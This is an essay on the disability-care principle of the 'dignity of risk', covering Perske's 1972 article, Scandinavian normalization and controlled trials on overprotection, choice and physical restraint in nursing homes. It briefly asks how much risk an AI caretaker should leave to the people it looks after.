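# The dignity of risk: what overprotection in disability care, elder care and parenting teaches about protective AI

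## Where the dignity of risk came from and what it claims

The dignity of risk is the principle that a person under care is entitled to a fair share of ordinary risk, because removing all of it harms their dignity and growth. The phrase entered disability services with Robert Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), an article in the journal *Mental Retardation*. Perske, a former pastoral counsellor, directed the Greater Omaha Association for Retarded Children. His title uses the professional term of the time for intellectual disability, a lasting limitation in reasoning and everyday skills that begins before adulthood. Workers in mental health and elder care have since adopted the principle.

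Perske accepted that the impulse to comfort, watch over or keep someone safe could be helpful at the right time. He objected to carers who act on that impulse too intensely, or on no other, until the person in their care no longer faces any ordinary danger.

The American institutions of the period explain some of Perske's urgency. Thomas (2017), in *Normalization*, describes them as large and bleak, far from residents' families, with almost nothing useful for anyone to do. *In Honor of Robert Perske*, from the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities, includes his recollection of working in one where more than 10 percent of people were dying of nutrition-related problems. He gave no dates or records for the figure, but it suggests that residents could lose their freedom without gaining much safety.

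### What Perske saw

Early in the article, Perske tells a story from an institution he does not name. Billy, a ten-year-old boy with a severe disability, wandered into nearby woods in freezing weather, and the institution called its off-duty staff back to search. Two teenage residents with moderate disabilities, Ray and Elmer, asked a staff member if they could help. The staff member sought permission through the chain of command, which took some time. Ray and Elmer then found Billy. The superintendent sent them letters of commendation, and the staff began to look differently at the 75 other adolescents with moderate disabilities who lived there, any of whom might have joined the search sooner.

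This is one anecdote, and it ended well. But it shows that the burden of overprotection (protection beyond what the person's condition or the size of the danger calls for) can fall on somebody else, in this case Billy, who waited in the cold.

Most of the article describes a study tour of Sweden and Denmark, funded by an award from the National Association for Retarded Children. In Stockholm, Bengt Nirje, the head of the Swedish Association for Retarded Children, had started a youth club that brought together college students and young people with intellectual disabilities. Four years later there were 21 clubs of about 20 members each. A young person with a disability became a full member only after learning to travel alone from home to the clubroom in the city centre. Leaders also took groups to unfamiliar districts and expected everyone to get home alone afterwards, by asking strangers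 for directions and working out the right bus or underground line. On some outings the leaders arranged to be "called away" and left the members to entertain themselves.

Elsewhere in Sweden, the exposure was gradual. Pupils at a boarding school near Vingåker spent a weekend looking after themselves, then returned to the school to talk about how it had gone. At Flen, people leaving an institution moved first into a hostel with training and supervision, and later into flats where they lived alone.

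The factories were the part most likely to alarm an American visitor. In the Örebro district, Perske watched a 19-year-old man with Down syndrome work a punch press ten to twelve feet high that could have crushed his hand. At the Frykstagården workshop, 15 deaf adolescents and young men with intellectual disabilities made parts on heavy lathes. Their foreman explained that an ordinary worker can hear when a machine is about to break. These workers could not, and a more nervous employer would have taken away their lathes, but to protect them he taught them to watch the machines closely.

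Housing raised the same issue. Local governments often required outside fire escapes, special exits and costly detection systems before a small group of disabled people could move into a two-storey house, but did not require them for an ordinary family of the same size. Newer Swedish and Danish residences, by contrast, had large windows, many outside doors and hanging lamps. Some had open spiral staircases, and Perske wrote that a person who walked down the wrong side of one could be maimed or killed.

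All this is thin evidence, as he partly acknowledges when he calls the Scandinavian efforts "still rather new and somewhat isolated". He doesn't count injuries at the presses, on the stairs or on the way home from the clubs, or compare these workshops with ones that kept people away from machines. The places he saw were proud of what they were doing. He suggests that the workers stayed safe because their foremen expected them to, but he calls this conjecture.

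Some of these cases also justify the risk better than others. A man working at a lathe gets a trade, a wage and a skill in return for the danger. An open spiral staircase makes a home look ordinary, which is worth something, but a railing would remove most of the danger without limiting anyone's freedom.

### Three claims and a limit

Perske runs three claims together, and they need different kinds of support.

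The claim about dignity is the moral claim that treating adults as unfit to face any danger insults them. It could be true of someone who never learns anything from the risk, and perhaps of someone who does not notice the insult. Researchers can ask people whether they feel respected, but no trial could show that respect matters.

On development, Perske claims that people need risk to grow, and that those who never face it stay less able than they could have been. Researchers can test this claim. If he is right, people who get graded chances to travel, cook or work should become more capable than similar people who do not.

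His remaining claim is that removing all risk lowers a person in the eyes of others. Gunnar Dybwad, a Brandeis University professor, had already described how this might happen. In *Action Implications, U.S.A. Today*, the closing chapter of a 1969 volume for the President's Committee on Mental Retardation, he asks the reader to picture a resident in a tiled hall with a drain in the floor, wearing diapers or an ill-fitting hospital coverall. An attendant who sees people in such surroundings every day comes to think of them as animals and of himself as their keeper. When an institution makes no demands on its residents, staff come to believe that the residents cannot learn, and the residents tend to go along with what Dybwad calls a "nonlearning" role. Low expectations then lead to fewer chances, which appears to confirm the expectations.

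Letting people take risks can develop their abilities and respect their dignity, but one benefit can apply without the other. A woman of 90 with advancing dementia will probably not become more capable by making her own tea, so the developmental claim barely applies to her, though the claim about dignity may be as strong as ever. A boy of twelve may resent the bus journey and feel no dignity in it, but still be better off for having learned the route.

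Perske set a limit on all three. He asked for a "fair and prudent" share of risk, in proportion to the person's functioning. He judged fairness by the risks other people face, and he remarks that the dangers in the Swedish and Danish workshops were normal for industry there. Prudence depends on the individual. He calls it dehumanizing to redesign a job solely because a disabled worker will do it, but only if that worker could do the original job as safely or as well as anybody else. He does not explain in the article who decides whether a risk is prudent, or what should happen when the person and the carer disagree. Most of the later argument about the principle has been over these two questions.

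People often attribute a passage beginning "Overprotection may appear on the surface to be kind" to the 1972 article, but it does not appear there. Walk on the Happy Side's *on dignity of risk* (2009), a parent's blog post, credits it to *Hope for the Families*, Perske's 1981 book for parents. A blog post is weak evidence, but the attribution is plausible because the passage reworks several sentences from the article's ending, and a later reader could easily have confused the two texts. The passage also makes the limit clearer than the article does. In this later wording, a risk is only a risk when nobody knows beforehand whether the person can succeed, so a carer who sets someone a task they are certain to fail is not offering them any dignity.

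### Normalization

Perske applied an existing idea, normalization, to a matter that its founders had mostly left implicit. According to The Therapeutic Care Journal's *'The Normalization Principle and its Human Management Implications' by Bengt Nirje*, the idea came in with a Danish Act of 5 June 1959, which required the national service for people with intellectual disabilities to give them living conditions as close as possible to everyone else's. Niels Erik Bank-Mikkelsen, who ran that service, described the aim as letting them "obtain an existence as close to the normal as possible".

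Nirje (1969), in *The Normalization Principle And Its Human Management Implications*, was the first to set out normalization systematically. He meant making the patterns and conditions of everyday life available to people with disabilities, however severe. A normal day includes getting up and getting dressed, and not going to bed before one's younger brothers and sisters because the staff are short-handed. A normal routine has home, work and leisure in different places. People should also learn to cope without panicking in situations they have not prepared for, and his Stockholm clubs practised this.

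Nirje lists eight facets of normal life, including respect for the person's own choices and wishes, and a world with both sexes in it. On contact between the sexes, he cites a 1967 Stockholm symposium whose members thought the dangers of letting men and women with disabilities mix had been "greatly exaggerated". Nirje does not list risk as a separate facet. Perske added that a life close to the ordinary must contain some danger, because ordinary life does. The editor of an abridged reprint of Perske calls this a radical proposal, because safety and protection had long guided services for people with disabilities.

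Wolf Wolfensberger brought normalization to North America. In an interview, Nirje recalled that he met Wolfensberger after a lecture in Nebraska, and that Dybwad then told Wolfensberger to go and see Scandinavia for himself if he doubted what he had heard. Wolfensberger went in 1969. His version of the principle called for using culturally normative means to establish behaviour and characteristics that are as culturally normative as possible.

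Nirje and Wolfensberger disagreed over the last part of that definition. Nirje wanted to normalize the conditions of life and let people live in them as they chose. The Therapeutic Care Journal reports that he later regretted writing of "norms" because he thought Wolfensberger had read the word as a demand that people change their behaviour to fit in. Wolfensberger denied wanting to fit anyone to a statistical average. The difference still matters for risk. On Nirje's reading, a man with his own flat may keep odd hours and eat badly. A service that tries to make his behaviour normal could correct him for both, in which case the flat would have given him little freedom.

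Wolfensberger was also less enthusiastic than Perske about Denmark and Sweden. In his chapter of Flynn and Nitsch's *Normalization, Social Integration, and Community Services* (1980), he noted that in 1974 more than 8,000 Danes with intellectual disabilities still lived in institutions and fewer than 700 in hostels, out of a population of about five million. Sweden, with about eight million people, had over 13,000 in institutions and 2,000 in small settings. The number of Danish institutions had doubled since the late 1950s, while the number of people in them had hardly changed. The clubs and flats in Perske's article were therefore the exception in both countries.

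A different failure appeared as normalization spread in America. Thomas reports that Wolfensberger spent years from the mid-1970s opposing what he called "perversions" of the principle, such as leaving impaired people to fend for themselves without support. A service that wants to save money can use talk of risk and independence as cover. The Swedish programmes that Perske described provided training and a hostel stage before the flat, and somebody to talk to after the weekend.

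### From disability services to elder care

Disabled people themselves took up the principle. James Meadours, an American disability rights leader, tells his story in Meadours and Gaventa's *Dignity of Risk*. He entered the service system shortly before he turned 17 and went into a workshop programme whose purpose he did not understand. He later got a job in a clothes shop, and moved into a group home in 1987. In 1992, while watching the Super Bowl with friends from his church, he decided to get a place of his own. His move went well, and people whose moves went badly are less likely to become national speakers. But his story adds to Perske's article, in which professionals arrange nearly all the risks, because Meadours chose this one himself.

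The principle reached older people by several routes. Wolfensberger concluded early on that normalization applied to every group that society devalues, and in Flynn and Nitsch he complains about nursing homes next to cemeteries. In "The Dignity of Risk" (1980), the Princeton geographer Julian Wolpert argued that paternalism towards disabled people limits their personal freedom. In Australia, organisers of public meetings used *New directions for parents, families and professionals* (1983), a selection of Perske's writings that covered the need for risk, among other topics. Thirty years later, Joseph Ibrahim and Marie-Claire Davis examined in the *Australasian Journal on Ageing* what keeps care homes from applying the principle to their residents.

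The argument changed when it moved to elder care. Perske wrote mostly about young people who could expect to gain skills, whereas many care home residents are losing them and have fewer years to benefit from anything they learn. The dangers are also greater, since a fall that would bruise a man of 20 can break the hip of a woman of 85. But an old person has usually run their own life for decades and knows what they are giving up.

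### The terms of the argument

Suppose that a woman of 84 has fallen twice in her care home and still wants to walk to the garden alone.

Her carers have a duty of care, a legal and moral obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Another fall is foreseeable, but the duty doesn't require every possible step, and better shoes or a rail along the path might satisfy it. A locked garden door, like a belt or a sedative, would be a restrictive practice, meaning any measure that limits a person's movement or choices.

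Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The carers act paternalistically if they lock the door for her sake, but not if they lock it because they are short of staff, even if they give her family the same explanation. John Stuart Mill gave the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He allowed a bystander to seize a man who is about to step onto a bridge and does not know that it is unsafe, since the man does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible and the man knows of it, Mill thought that others should warn him and let him cross. Mill exempted children and people in no state to reflect from this rule. Care services look after many such people, so the rule leaves open much of what Perske wanted to settle.

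Autonomy means directing one's life by one's own choices. It does not require doing everything without help. The woman exercises it if she decides to go out and asks somebody to take her arm.

Competence here means what a person can do unaided, not what others allow them to do. The two are easy to confuse in a protective setting. If the woman had not gone out for a year, nobody would know how well she could manage the path, and the staff might blame frailty for difficulties caused by lack of practice.

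Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. England's Mental Capacity Act later wrote a similar test into law. Capacity can vary between decisions and over the course of a day, and it varies independently of competence. The woman may fully understand the danger but be unsteady on her feet, while her neighbour may walk well but not know that the garden gate opens onto a busy road. The case for letting the woman go rests on her right to choose, and a companion or a walking frame would help her. A secure garden that her neighbour can use whenever he likes may give him more freedom than an open gate and an anxious escort.

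### How protection could do harm

Perske asserted that overprotection stunts people but had no theory of how. Later writers on care have mostly drawn on three explanations, two from psychology and one from physiology.

Learned helplessness is passivity that follows experiences in which one's actions made no difference. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier demonstrated it in 1967 with dogs. One group received electric shocks that each dog could stop by pressing a panel with its head. A second group received the same shocks at the same moments but could do nothing to stop them. A third group received none. The experimenters then put every dog in a box where it could escape shock by jumping a low barrier. Dogs from the first and third groups soon learned to jump, but most of those from the second did not. Since the first two groups had received the same shocks, the difference had to come from whether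 the dogs could stop them. The explanation at the time was that the dogs in the second group had learned that their actions were useless and expected the same in the new situation.

Maier and Seligman reversed much of that account in 2016, in "Learned Helplessness at Fifty". Brain research, largely in rats, had persuaded them that passivity is the unlearned reaction to prolonged bad events. Such events activate the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which suppresses attempts to escape. An animal has to learn that it has control. Circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect that control and quieten the brainstem response, and the experience helps protect the animal when bad events happen later.

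The revision implies that people in care need repeated experience of actions that work, which a carer does not provide merely by stepping back. On the old account, it might have been enough to stop teaching people that their actions are useless. Writers on care tend to overlook a gap in the analogy, however. The animals had no control over pain, whereas an overprotected person often lacks control over comforts, such as being brought meals or having their buttons done up. The revised theory is about the response to bad events, so it fits a resident tied to a chair much better than one for whom kind staff do everything.

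Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, better covers help that is kindly meant. They hold that people need autonomy (the sense of acting willingly), competence (the feeling of being effective) and relatedness (close ties with others) to stay motivated and well. Competence in this sense is narrower than competence as defined above, since a person can be able and not feel it. Unrequested help can frustrate both autonomy and competence, because the helper takes over the decision along with the task. The same help should therefore do less damage when the person has asked for it. Much of the support for the theory comes from questionnaires in which people whose needs are satisfied also tend to report wellbeing. These can't show by themselves which comes first, and people who feel well may also find it easier to take charge of their lives.

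Disuse alone can make people less capable. Muscles that bear no load shrink, balance deteriorates without practice, and people forget how to do things that others always do for them. The London physician Richard Asher warned of this in his 1947 essay "The Dangers of Going to Bed", when doctors prescribed rest for almost everything. In 2007 Patrick Kortebein and colleagues put a dozen healthy older volunteers to bed for ten days and found that they lost about a kilogram of lean tissue from their legs. In a care home, disuse can reinforce itself. If staff discourage a woman from walking because she might fall, her legs weaken, which makes a fall more likely and gives the staff more reason to discourage her.

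The three explanations imply different remedies, and a carer can satisfy one while neglecting another. Someone who freely chooses to be carried everywhere is fully autonomous by the standard of self-determination theory but will still lose the strength to walk. Compulsory exercise would preserve that strength but give the person no more control than before.

An AI caretaker is an AI system whose task includes keeping a person, or people in general, safe and well. It might prevent many small dangers that no nurse or parent has time to deal with. How much ordinary risk should it leave to the people it looks after, and who should decide?

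## Controlled experiments on help and choice in nursing homes and hospitals

Several researchers have run experiments in nursing homes and hospitals to test whether unneeded help makes old people less capable. In an ordinary care home, the frailest residents usually get the most help, so help and decline go together even if the help does no harm. If researchers assign the help at random, the groups should be similarly frail at the start, and any later difference between them is easier to attribute to the help.

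### Help with a jigsaw puzzle

Jerry Avorn, a physician at Harvard Medical School, and Ellen Langer, a Harvard psychologist, ran the most direct test and published it in 1982 as "Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients." They randomly assigned 72 residents to three groups and tested them on a simple jigsaw puzzle. In the helped group's practice sessions, an experimenter put pieces in place for the residents. In the encouraged group's sessions, the experimenter offered encouragement but left the pieces to the residents. The untreated group had no practice sessions. Avorn and Langer then compared how well the residents managed the puzzle.

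The encouraged residents did best, as expected, since they had practised. The helped residents did worst, below even the untreated group. The experiment would have shown very little without that untreated group, because a gap between helped and encouraged residents could mean that encouragement works and help makes no difference.

Lack of practice alone cannot explain the result. Residents who watch someone else place the pieces learn less than those who place them themselves, so they should fall behind the encouraged group. But even a little practice should have helped them do at least as well as people who had none, so unless the gap arose by chance, something about the help set them back.

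Avorn and Langer's design does not show why the residents who were helped did worse. They may have taken the help as a sign that others thought them incapable, and believed it. They may have come to expect help and waited for it during the test. Or they may have lost interest in the puzzle because it no longer felt like theirs. Lost confidence could spread to other tasks, whereas a habit of waiting might wear off after a few sessions alone, and boredom would have little to do with disability. Learned helplessness fits only loosely, because nothing unpleasant happened to anyone.

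The right remedy depends on the cause. A care assistant who is worried about a man's confidence can tell him she knows he can do up his shirt himself, and that she is only doing it because the minibus is waiting. That won't help if he has got used to waiting for someone to do it for him. He then needs time to do up the buttons on his own.

Doing a jigsaw puzzle is also very different from getting dressed. The puzzle was a new task with no purpose outside the experiment, and a few sessions of help might easily shake a person's confidence in it. Most residents have dressed themselves for 70 years or more, and one assisted morning is unlikely to persuade them that they can't. But a care home may help them dress every morning for years, and no experimenter has tried to reproduce that. Psychologists have since run similar short experiments in which adults take over a child's task.

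The experimenters also helped residents with a task that they could do at least partly on their own. Many people in nursing homes cannot dress alone, and leaving them to struggle would be neglect. The result supports a fairly narrow rule that carers should not take over the parts of a task that the person can manage. The word "disability" in the title is a strong term, since it refers to poor scores on a jigsaw puzzle.

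### A plant and some choices

In 1976, Langer and Judith Rodin of Yale published *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*. They suspected that many nursing home residents were debilitated partly because they had almost no decisions to make, and that some of the damage was reversible.

Langer and Rodin ran the experiment at a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Correlational findings*. They picked two floors whose residents seemed similar and randomly assigned a treatment to each. The home's administrator then held a meeting in each floor's lounge. On the fourth floor, she told residents that they were responsible for themselves and could make choices, and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and the staff watered the plants. The fourth-floor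 residents' choices included where to meet guests and what activities to do, according to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010).

Three weeks later, the fourth floor had improved more than the second in alertness, active participation and general wellbeing. Average happiness, converted to a scale of 0 to 10, rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference between those changes, about half a point, was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce one as large less than one time in 20. Only 45 people answered, about half of those on the two floors. The fourth floor was also about a third of a point happier than the second before the administrator had spoken to anybody.

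The study's main weakness is that Langer and Rodin gave each speech to a whole floor. In *Hotels and houseplants*, Mike Hall, a software engineer who produces a sceptics' podcast, suggests that the residents upstairs might have been fitter, or that one floor might have had more sunlight or kinder staff. Langer and Rodin chose this design because neighbours who heard different speeches would have discussed them. But with only two floors, if the fourth was going to do better anyway, it still had an even chance of getting the speech about responsibility. Questioning more people on the same two floors would not have solved this problem.

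The treatment for fourth-floor residents also combined a speech, some choices and a plant to look after, so nobody can say which of these mattered, though popular accounts tend to credit the plant.

### Seven deaths and thirteen

Rodin and Langer followed up after 18 months and published the results in 1977. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more highly, but the experiment became famous for the difference in deaths. Seven of the 47 residents on the fourth floor had died (15 percent), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second (30 percent).

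The 1977 paper gave a z value of 3.14 for this difference. A z value is a difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces. Chance alone would produce a value at least as far from zero as 3.14 about 2 times in 1,000. The journal printed a correction a year later. Psychologist Christopher Green described it on a mailing list for psychology teachers and reported that the correct value was 1.74 (Green, 2014). Chance would produce a value at least that far from zero about 8 times in 100. Hall quotes the corrected value as 1.73.

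The counts support the correction. The two death rates differ by 14.7 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is

√(0.149 × 0.851 / 47 + 0.295 × 0.705 / 44) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 points.

The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, therefore runs from a death rate about 2 percentage points higher on the fourth floor to one about 32 points lower. Green ran a standard chi-square test on the same counts and got 2.84, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual level. He says the 1977 paper used a less common method, an arcsine transformation of the two proportions. That method gives 1.70 from the exact counts, or 1.73 with the death rates first rounded to 15 and 30 percent, neither of which is close to 3.14.

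The most quoted finding in this literature is a difference of about three deaths. Seven people died on the fourth floor, and about ten would have died there if both floors had had the same death rate.

In the correction, Rodin and Langer asked for "a more cautious interpretation" of the deaths. Few later writers seem to have seen the correction. James Coyne, an emeritus professor of psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, counted 848 citations of the plant study and six of the correction, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care.

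Coyne calls any effect on mortality "likely spurious". Hall concludes that there was no true effect, but the numbers are compatible with both no effect and a large one. In the exchange that Green joined, Stuart McKelvie of Bishop's University wrote that he had reread both papers and found no serious errors of method. He pointed out that the raters did not know which treatment each resident had received, and that Rodin and Langer had expressed surprise at the deaths. But blind rating does not remove differences between the two floors. The follow-up is weak evidence that the treatment saved lives, and far too weak to support the version students usually hear.

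### Visits that stopped

In 1976 Richard Schulz reported an experiment that tested the effect of control separately from that of attention. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups, three of which received visits from college students. The first group decided how often the students came and how long they stayed. The second received visits of similar number and length and knew in advance when they would happen, but had no say in them. The third received comparable visits without warning, and the fourth received none.

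Residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health and wellbeing than those who had surprise visits or no visits. Residents who only knew when the students were coming also did better, and Schulz found no reliable difference between these two groups. Predictability seemed to account for the benefit. If so, a home could get much the same result from a timetable that staff set and kept to, without giving residents more autonomy. But each group had only about ten people, so Schulz could easily have missed a real benefit of control.

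Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment ended, and reported in 1978 that no benefit had lasted. The residents who had gained from controllable or predictable visits had declined steeply in health and zest for life once the students stopped coming. The groups were tiny by then, so a few illnesses could have shaped the averages. Still, the result suggests that a short pilot scheme in a care home could harm residents when it ends.

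Langer and Rodin's residents apparently kept their gains, while Schulz's lost theirs. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the fourth-floor speech had encouraged residents to see themselves as responsible for their own lives, which they could still believe after the researchers left, whereas control over a student's visits ended when the visits did. The explanation is reasonable, but it relies on comparing two small experiments in different homes, and the lasting effect in Langer and Rodin's experiment may be due to other differences between the floors.

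### A hospital unit

Larger trials have tested whole ways of running a ward or a home. In *A randomized trial of care in a hospital medical unit especially designed* (1995), Seth Landefeld and colleagues randomly assigned 651 patients aged 70 or over who needed general medical care at a teaching hospital in Ohio to either the usual wards or a unit designed to help people keep or regain their independence.

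The unit had handrails, uncluttered hallways, and large clocks and calendars. Staff followed set procedures for preventing disability and for rehabilitation, and planned each discharge aiming to get the patient home. They also reviewed treatment closely to limit harm from drugs and procedures. The main measure was the change from admission to discharge in how many of five basic activities a patient could do alone: bathing, dressing, using the toilet, moving from bed to chair, and eating.

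Of the 303 patients who survived their stay on the unit, 34 percent left more independent than when they arrived, compared with 24 percent of the 300 survivors on the usual wards. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points. A smaller share of the unit's patients left less independent (16 percent, compared with 21 percent on the usual wards), but that difference could be due to chance. Twenty-four patients died in each group, and length of stay and hospital charges were similar.

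Fourteen percent of the unit's surviving patients went on to a long-term care institution, compared with 22 percent of the others. Among patients who went home, about 10 percent in each group entered an institution within three months. The unit's rate would probably have been higher if staff had been sending home people who were unable to cope.

This is much better evidence than the plant or puzzle experiments that care organised around independence can leave people more able. Landefeld and colleagues assigned individual patients, studied enough of them, and measured outcomes that matter to anyone who wants to live at home. However, they could not separate the effects of the programme's parts. A patient who stops taking a drug that makes her drowsy may start dressing herself whatever the ward's philosophy. The unit also had handrails and closer medical supervision while its staff expected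 patients to do more for themselves, so it did not achieve its results by withdrawing protection.

### Forty-one care homes

The same approach did less well in care homes. In *Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls*, Kerse, Peri and colleagues (2008) recruited 682 residents, with an average age of 84, from 41 homes in two New Zealand cities. The homes were for people who needed some help but could usually walk a little and feed themselves.

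In half the homes, a specially trained nurse helped each resident choose a goal that meant something to them and required more physical activity. She then built a programme from everyday movements. A resident who struggled to get out of a chair might start by standing up five times, twice a day, and add repetitions as her legs got stronger. The plan went on the bedroom wall, and the home's care assistants were to carry it out. Residents in the other homes received two social visits so that they also had some extra attention.

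After a year, Kerse and colleagues found no overall effect on function, quality of life or falls. Residents with normal cognition may have kept slightly more of their everyday function. Their average score for basic leg function fell from 48.8 to 47.7, while the comparison group's fell from 49.5 to 46.5. Kerse and colleagues doubted that such differences mattered clinically.

Residents with impaired cognition gained nothing, and more of them had pronounced depressive symptoms after the activity programme than after the social visits. Depression was a secondary outcome and the result comes from one subgroup, so it may be a chance finding. Kerse and colleagues thought that people may need normal cognition to see a goal as their own. A woman who has forgotten choosing her goal might well see the plan on her wall as a list of orders, and if so, a programme meant to increase her independence would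 have put her under more direction.

Poor uptake may not explain the weak results. The nurses reported that 44 percent of residents in the activity group did few or no sessions, but residents who did more sessions or reached their goals fared no better than the others. Staff filled in the activity checklists less than half the time, so the records could hide a modest benefit, though probably not a large one.

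The team had succeeded with the same approach in an earlier, smaller trial before trying it in a representative set of homes. Howard Kelman had similarly disappointing results with disabled residents on public assistance in New York City. He concluded in *An Experiment in the Rehabilitation of Nursing Home Patients* that their potential to improve in self-care was extremely limited. Illness may already determine much of what people can do by the time they enter a nursing home.

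Kerse and colleagues randomly assigned whole homes, because training the staff would affect every resident. People who live in the same place tend to do well or badly together, so each extra resident adds less information than someone from elsewhere would. The researchers corrected for this with a standard method, which is to multiply the number of people needed by a design effect. In its simplest form this is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each home or floor and ρ measures how similar their results are. The same correction is useful for interpreting the plant study.

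Kerse and colleagues assumed an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.02 for mobility. With about 45 people on a floor, the same value would give the plant study a design effect of roughly 1.9. The interval for the difference in death rates would then run from about 9 percentage points higher on the fourth floor to 38 lower. This is only an illustration, since the right value for deaths may be quite different and nobody can estimate it from two floors.

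### Training the staff

Other trials put more effort into the carers. In function-focused care, nursing staff coach people to do as much of each daily task as they can. Barbara Resnick and colleagues tested an early version, called restorative care, with 487 residents of 12 nursing homes in Maryland. They tried to motivate the nursing assistants as well as the residents, and in 2009 they reported better gait and balance, with gains in walking, bathing and climbing stairs. The contrast with the New Zealand trial suggests that the assistants' commitment matters, although the two trials also differed in their residents and measures.

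Reablement applies the same idea to people who live at home. For a limited period, home care workers help clients relearn tasks such as cooking or washing, instead of doing the tasks for them indefinitely. Andy Cochrane and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the Cochrane Library in 2016 and found only two eligible trials, with 811 participants in total. Reablement might slightly improve function after nine to twelve months, but they rated the evidence as very low quality.

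A more recent Dutch trial came close to testing Avorn and Langer's lesson in ordinary working conditions. Teuni Rooijackers and colleagues trained home care teams to do things with their clients instead of for them. They reported in 2021 that after a year the trial's 264 clients were just as sedentary whether or not their team had been trained. Staff may agree with the principle but still find it quicker to do tasks themselves.

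### What the small experiments could detect

Kerse and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of 2 points on a mobility scale that runs from 0 to 20. They expected residents to average 15, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 6. With about 24 people in each group, as in Avorn and Langer's experiment, the difference would have to be about 5 points for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With ten in each group, as in Schulz's experiment, it would have to be about 8 points, but a resident who started at the expected average could gain only 5.

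When an experiment that small produces a significant result, it usually overestimates the effect, because a difference of ordinary size would have needed some luck to reach significance. Avorn and Langer's finding is therefore better evidence that help can set people back than of how much it does so. The jigsaw scores are not a reliable guide to what would happen if a nursing home stopped cutting up its residents' food.

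The small experiments also involved little danger. Perske had asked for people to face risks that could hurt them, but the tasks in these experiments, such as looking after a plant or doing a jigsaw, were unlikely to hurt anyone. Kerse and colleagues did check the homes' records for falls over the year. Residents in the activity programme fell no sooner than the others, though many had hardly done the exercises.

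## Fall prevention: trials and policy changes on restraints, alarms and penalties

Carers restrict old people's movements mainly to stop them falling. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted more than 41,000 deaths from falls among Americans aged 65 and over in 2023, about 70 for every 100,000 people of that age. Roughly one hospital patient in 50 falls during a stay, and about a quarter of those falls cause an injury.

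A broken hip can also end a person's independence, so preventing a fall may protect freedom as well as safety. Few people object to handrails, but there is dispute over measures that are supposed to prevent falls by keeping people still.

### Belts and bed rails

Around 1990, 28 to 37 percent of residents in American long-term care were physically restrained (Lai, Chow and colleagues, 2011, *The Effect of a Restraint Reduction Program on Physical Restraint Rates*). Staff used vests, wrist ties, belts, and chairs that residents could not get out of. The Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987 gave residents a right to be free from restraints imposed for discipline or staff convenience. Its reforms took effect in October 1990, and by 2007 the rate had dropped to about 5 percent.

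No group of American homes stayed outside the Act for comparison, so the exact share of the drop it caused is unknown. However, residents' needs did not change enough in 17 years to explain a fivefold drop. The drop shows that a whole country's nursing homes can manage with few restraints, but it doesn't show whether residents fell more or less often.

*Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes* (Hakverdioğlu Yönt, Kisa and Princeton, 2023) found published restraint rates from 1.9 percent in the United States to 84.9 percent in Spain. Some of that gap comes from definitions, since not every researcher counts bed rails. But rates also differ widely within Germany, where a survey of 30 homes found a range of 4 to 59 percent, as cited in *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints* (Haut, Köpke and colleagues, 2009). The homes' residents may have differed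 somewhat, but a gap that wide suggests that many people were restrained because of the habits of the home they lived in.

Staff most often say that they restrain people to prevent falls. In 1996, Elizabeth Capezuti and colleagues compared falls among restrained and unrestrained nursing home residents. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use* (Huizing, Hamers and colleagues, 2006) reports that restraint in that study was not associated with a lower risk of falls or injuries, even among residents whom staff were likely to restrain.

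The weakness of this comparison is that staff put belts on the people they expect to fall. If belts halved the risk for residents who had twice the usual risk, the two groups would fall equally often and the belts would look useless. Capezuti and colleagues reduced the problem by concentrating on similar residents, but nurses know things about a resident's balance that no researcher has recorded. The same problem affects studies that link restraint to earlier death and faster mental decline, since sicker people are more likely to be restrained. Some harms are clear without statistics, though, such as residents strangling in their restraints while trying to get out of them.

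### Trials of taking restraints away

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which homes get help to reduce restraint. In an early American trial that Lois Evans and colleagues published in 1997, restraint fell by 56 percent in a home where staff received six months of training and regular advice from a specialist nurse. But the trial had only one home for each of its three treatments, so it had the same flaw as Langer and Rodin's plant experiment.

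Huizing and colleagues trained nurses on three Dutch dementia wards, gave no training on two others, and had observers check for restraints four times in 24 hours. Restraint use hardly changed on the trained wards (55 percent before and 56 percent after) but rose from 56 to 70 percent on the other two. The training may have prevented a similar rise, or a problem specific to the two untrained wards may have caused the increase there.

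The German trial that Haut and colleagues planned was much larger, with 36 nursing homes that each had at least a fifth of their residents in restraints. Half the homes received a 90-minute session for all nurses, a one-day workshop for at least one nominated nurse, and leaflets for relatives. These homes also put up a signed declaration in the foyer. Sascha Köpke and colleagues reported in 2012 that after six months, 22.6 percent of residents in these homes were restrained, compared with 29.1 percent in the others, with no significant difference in falls or fractures.

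Brugnolli, Canzan and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Educational Training or Multicomponent Programs to Prevent the Use*, pooled 12 randomised trials. Training alone cut the risk of being restrained by 44 percent, and programmes that added components such as specialist advice or a policy change cut it by 17 percent. The training figure may well be an overestimate, because adding components would not be expected to weaken the effect, and the figure comes from fewer than 1,200 residents, compared with almost 17,000 for the broader programmes. Training alone also had no clear effect at the later follow-ups.

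Ralph Möhler and colleagues were more cautious in their 2023 update of the Cochrane review. They judged that programmes to change a whole home's policy probably reduce the number of restrained residents by about 14 percent and the use of belts by nearly half. They were uncertain whether simple training has any effect. They found little or no effect on falls.

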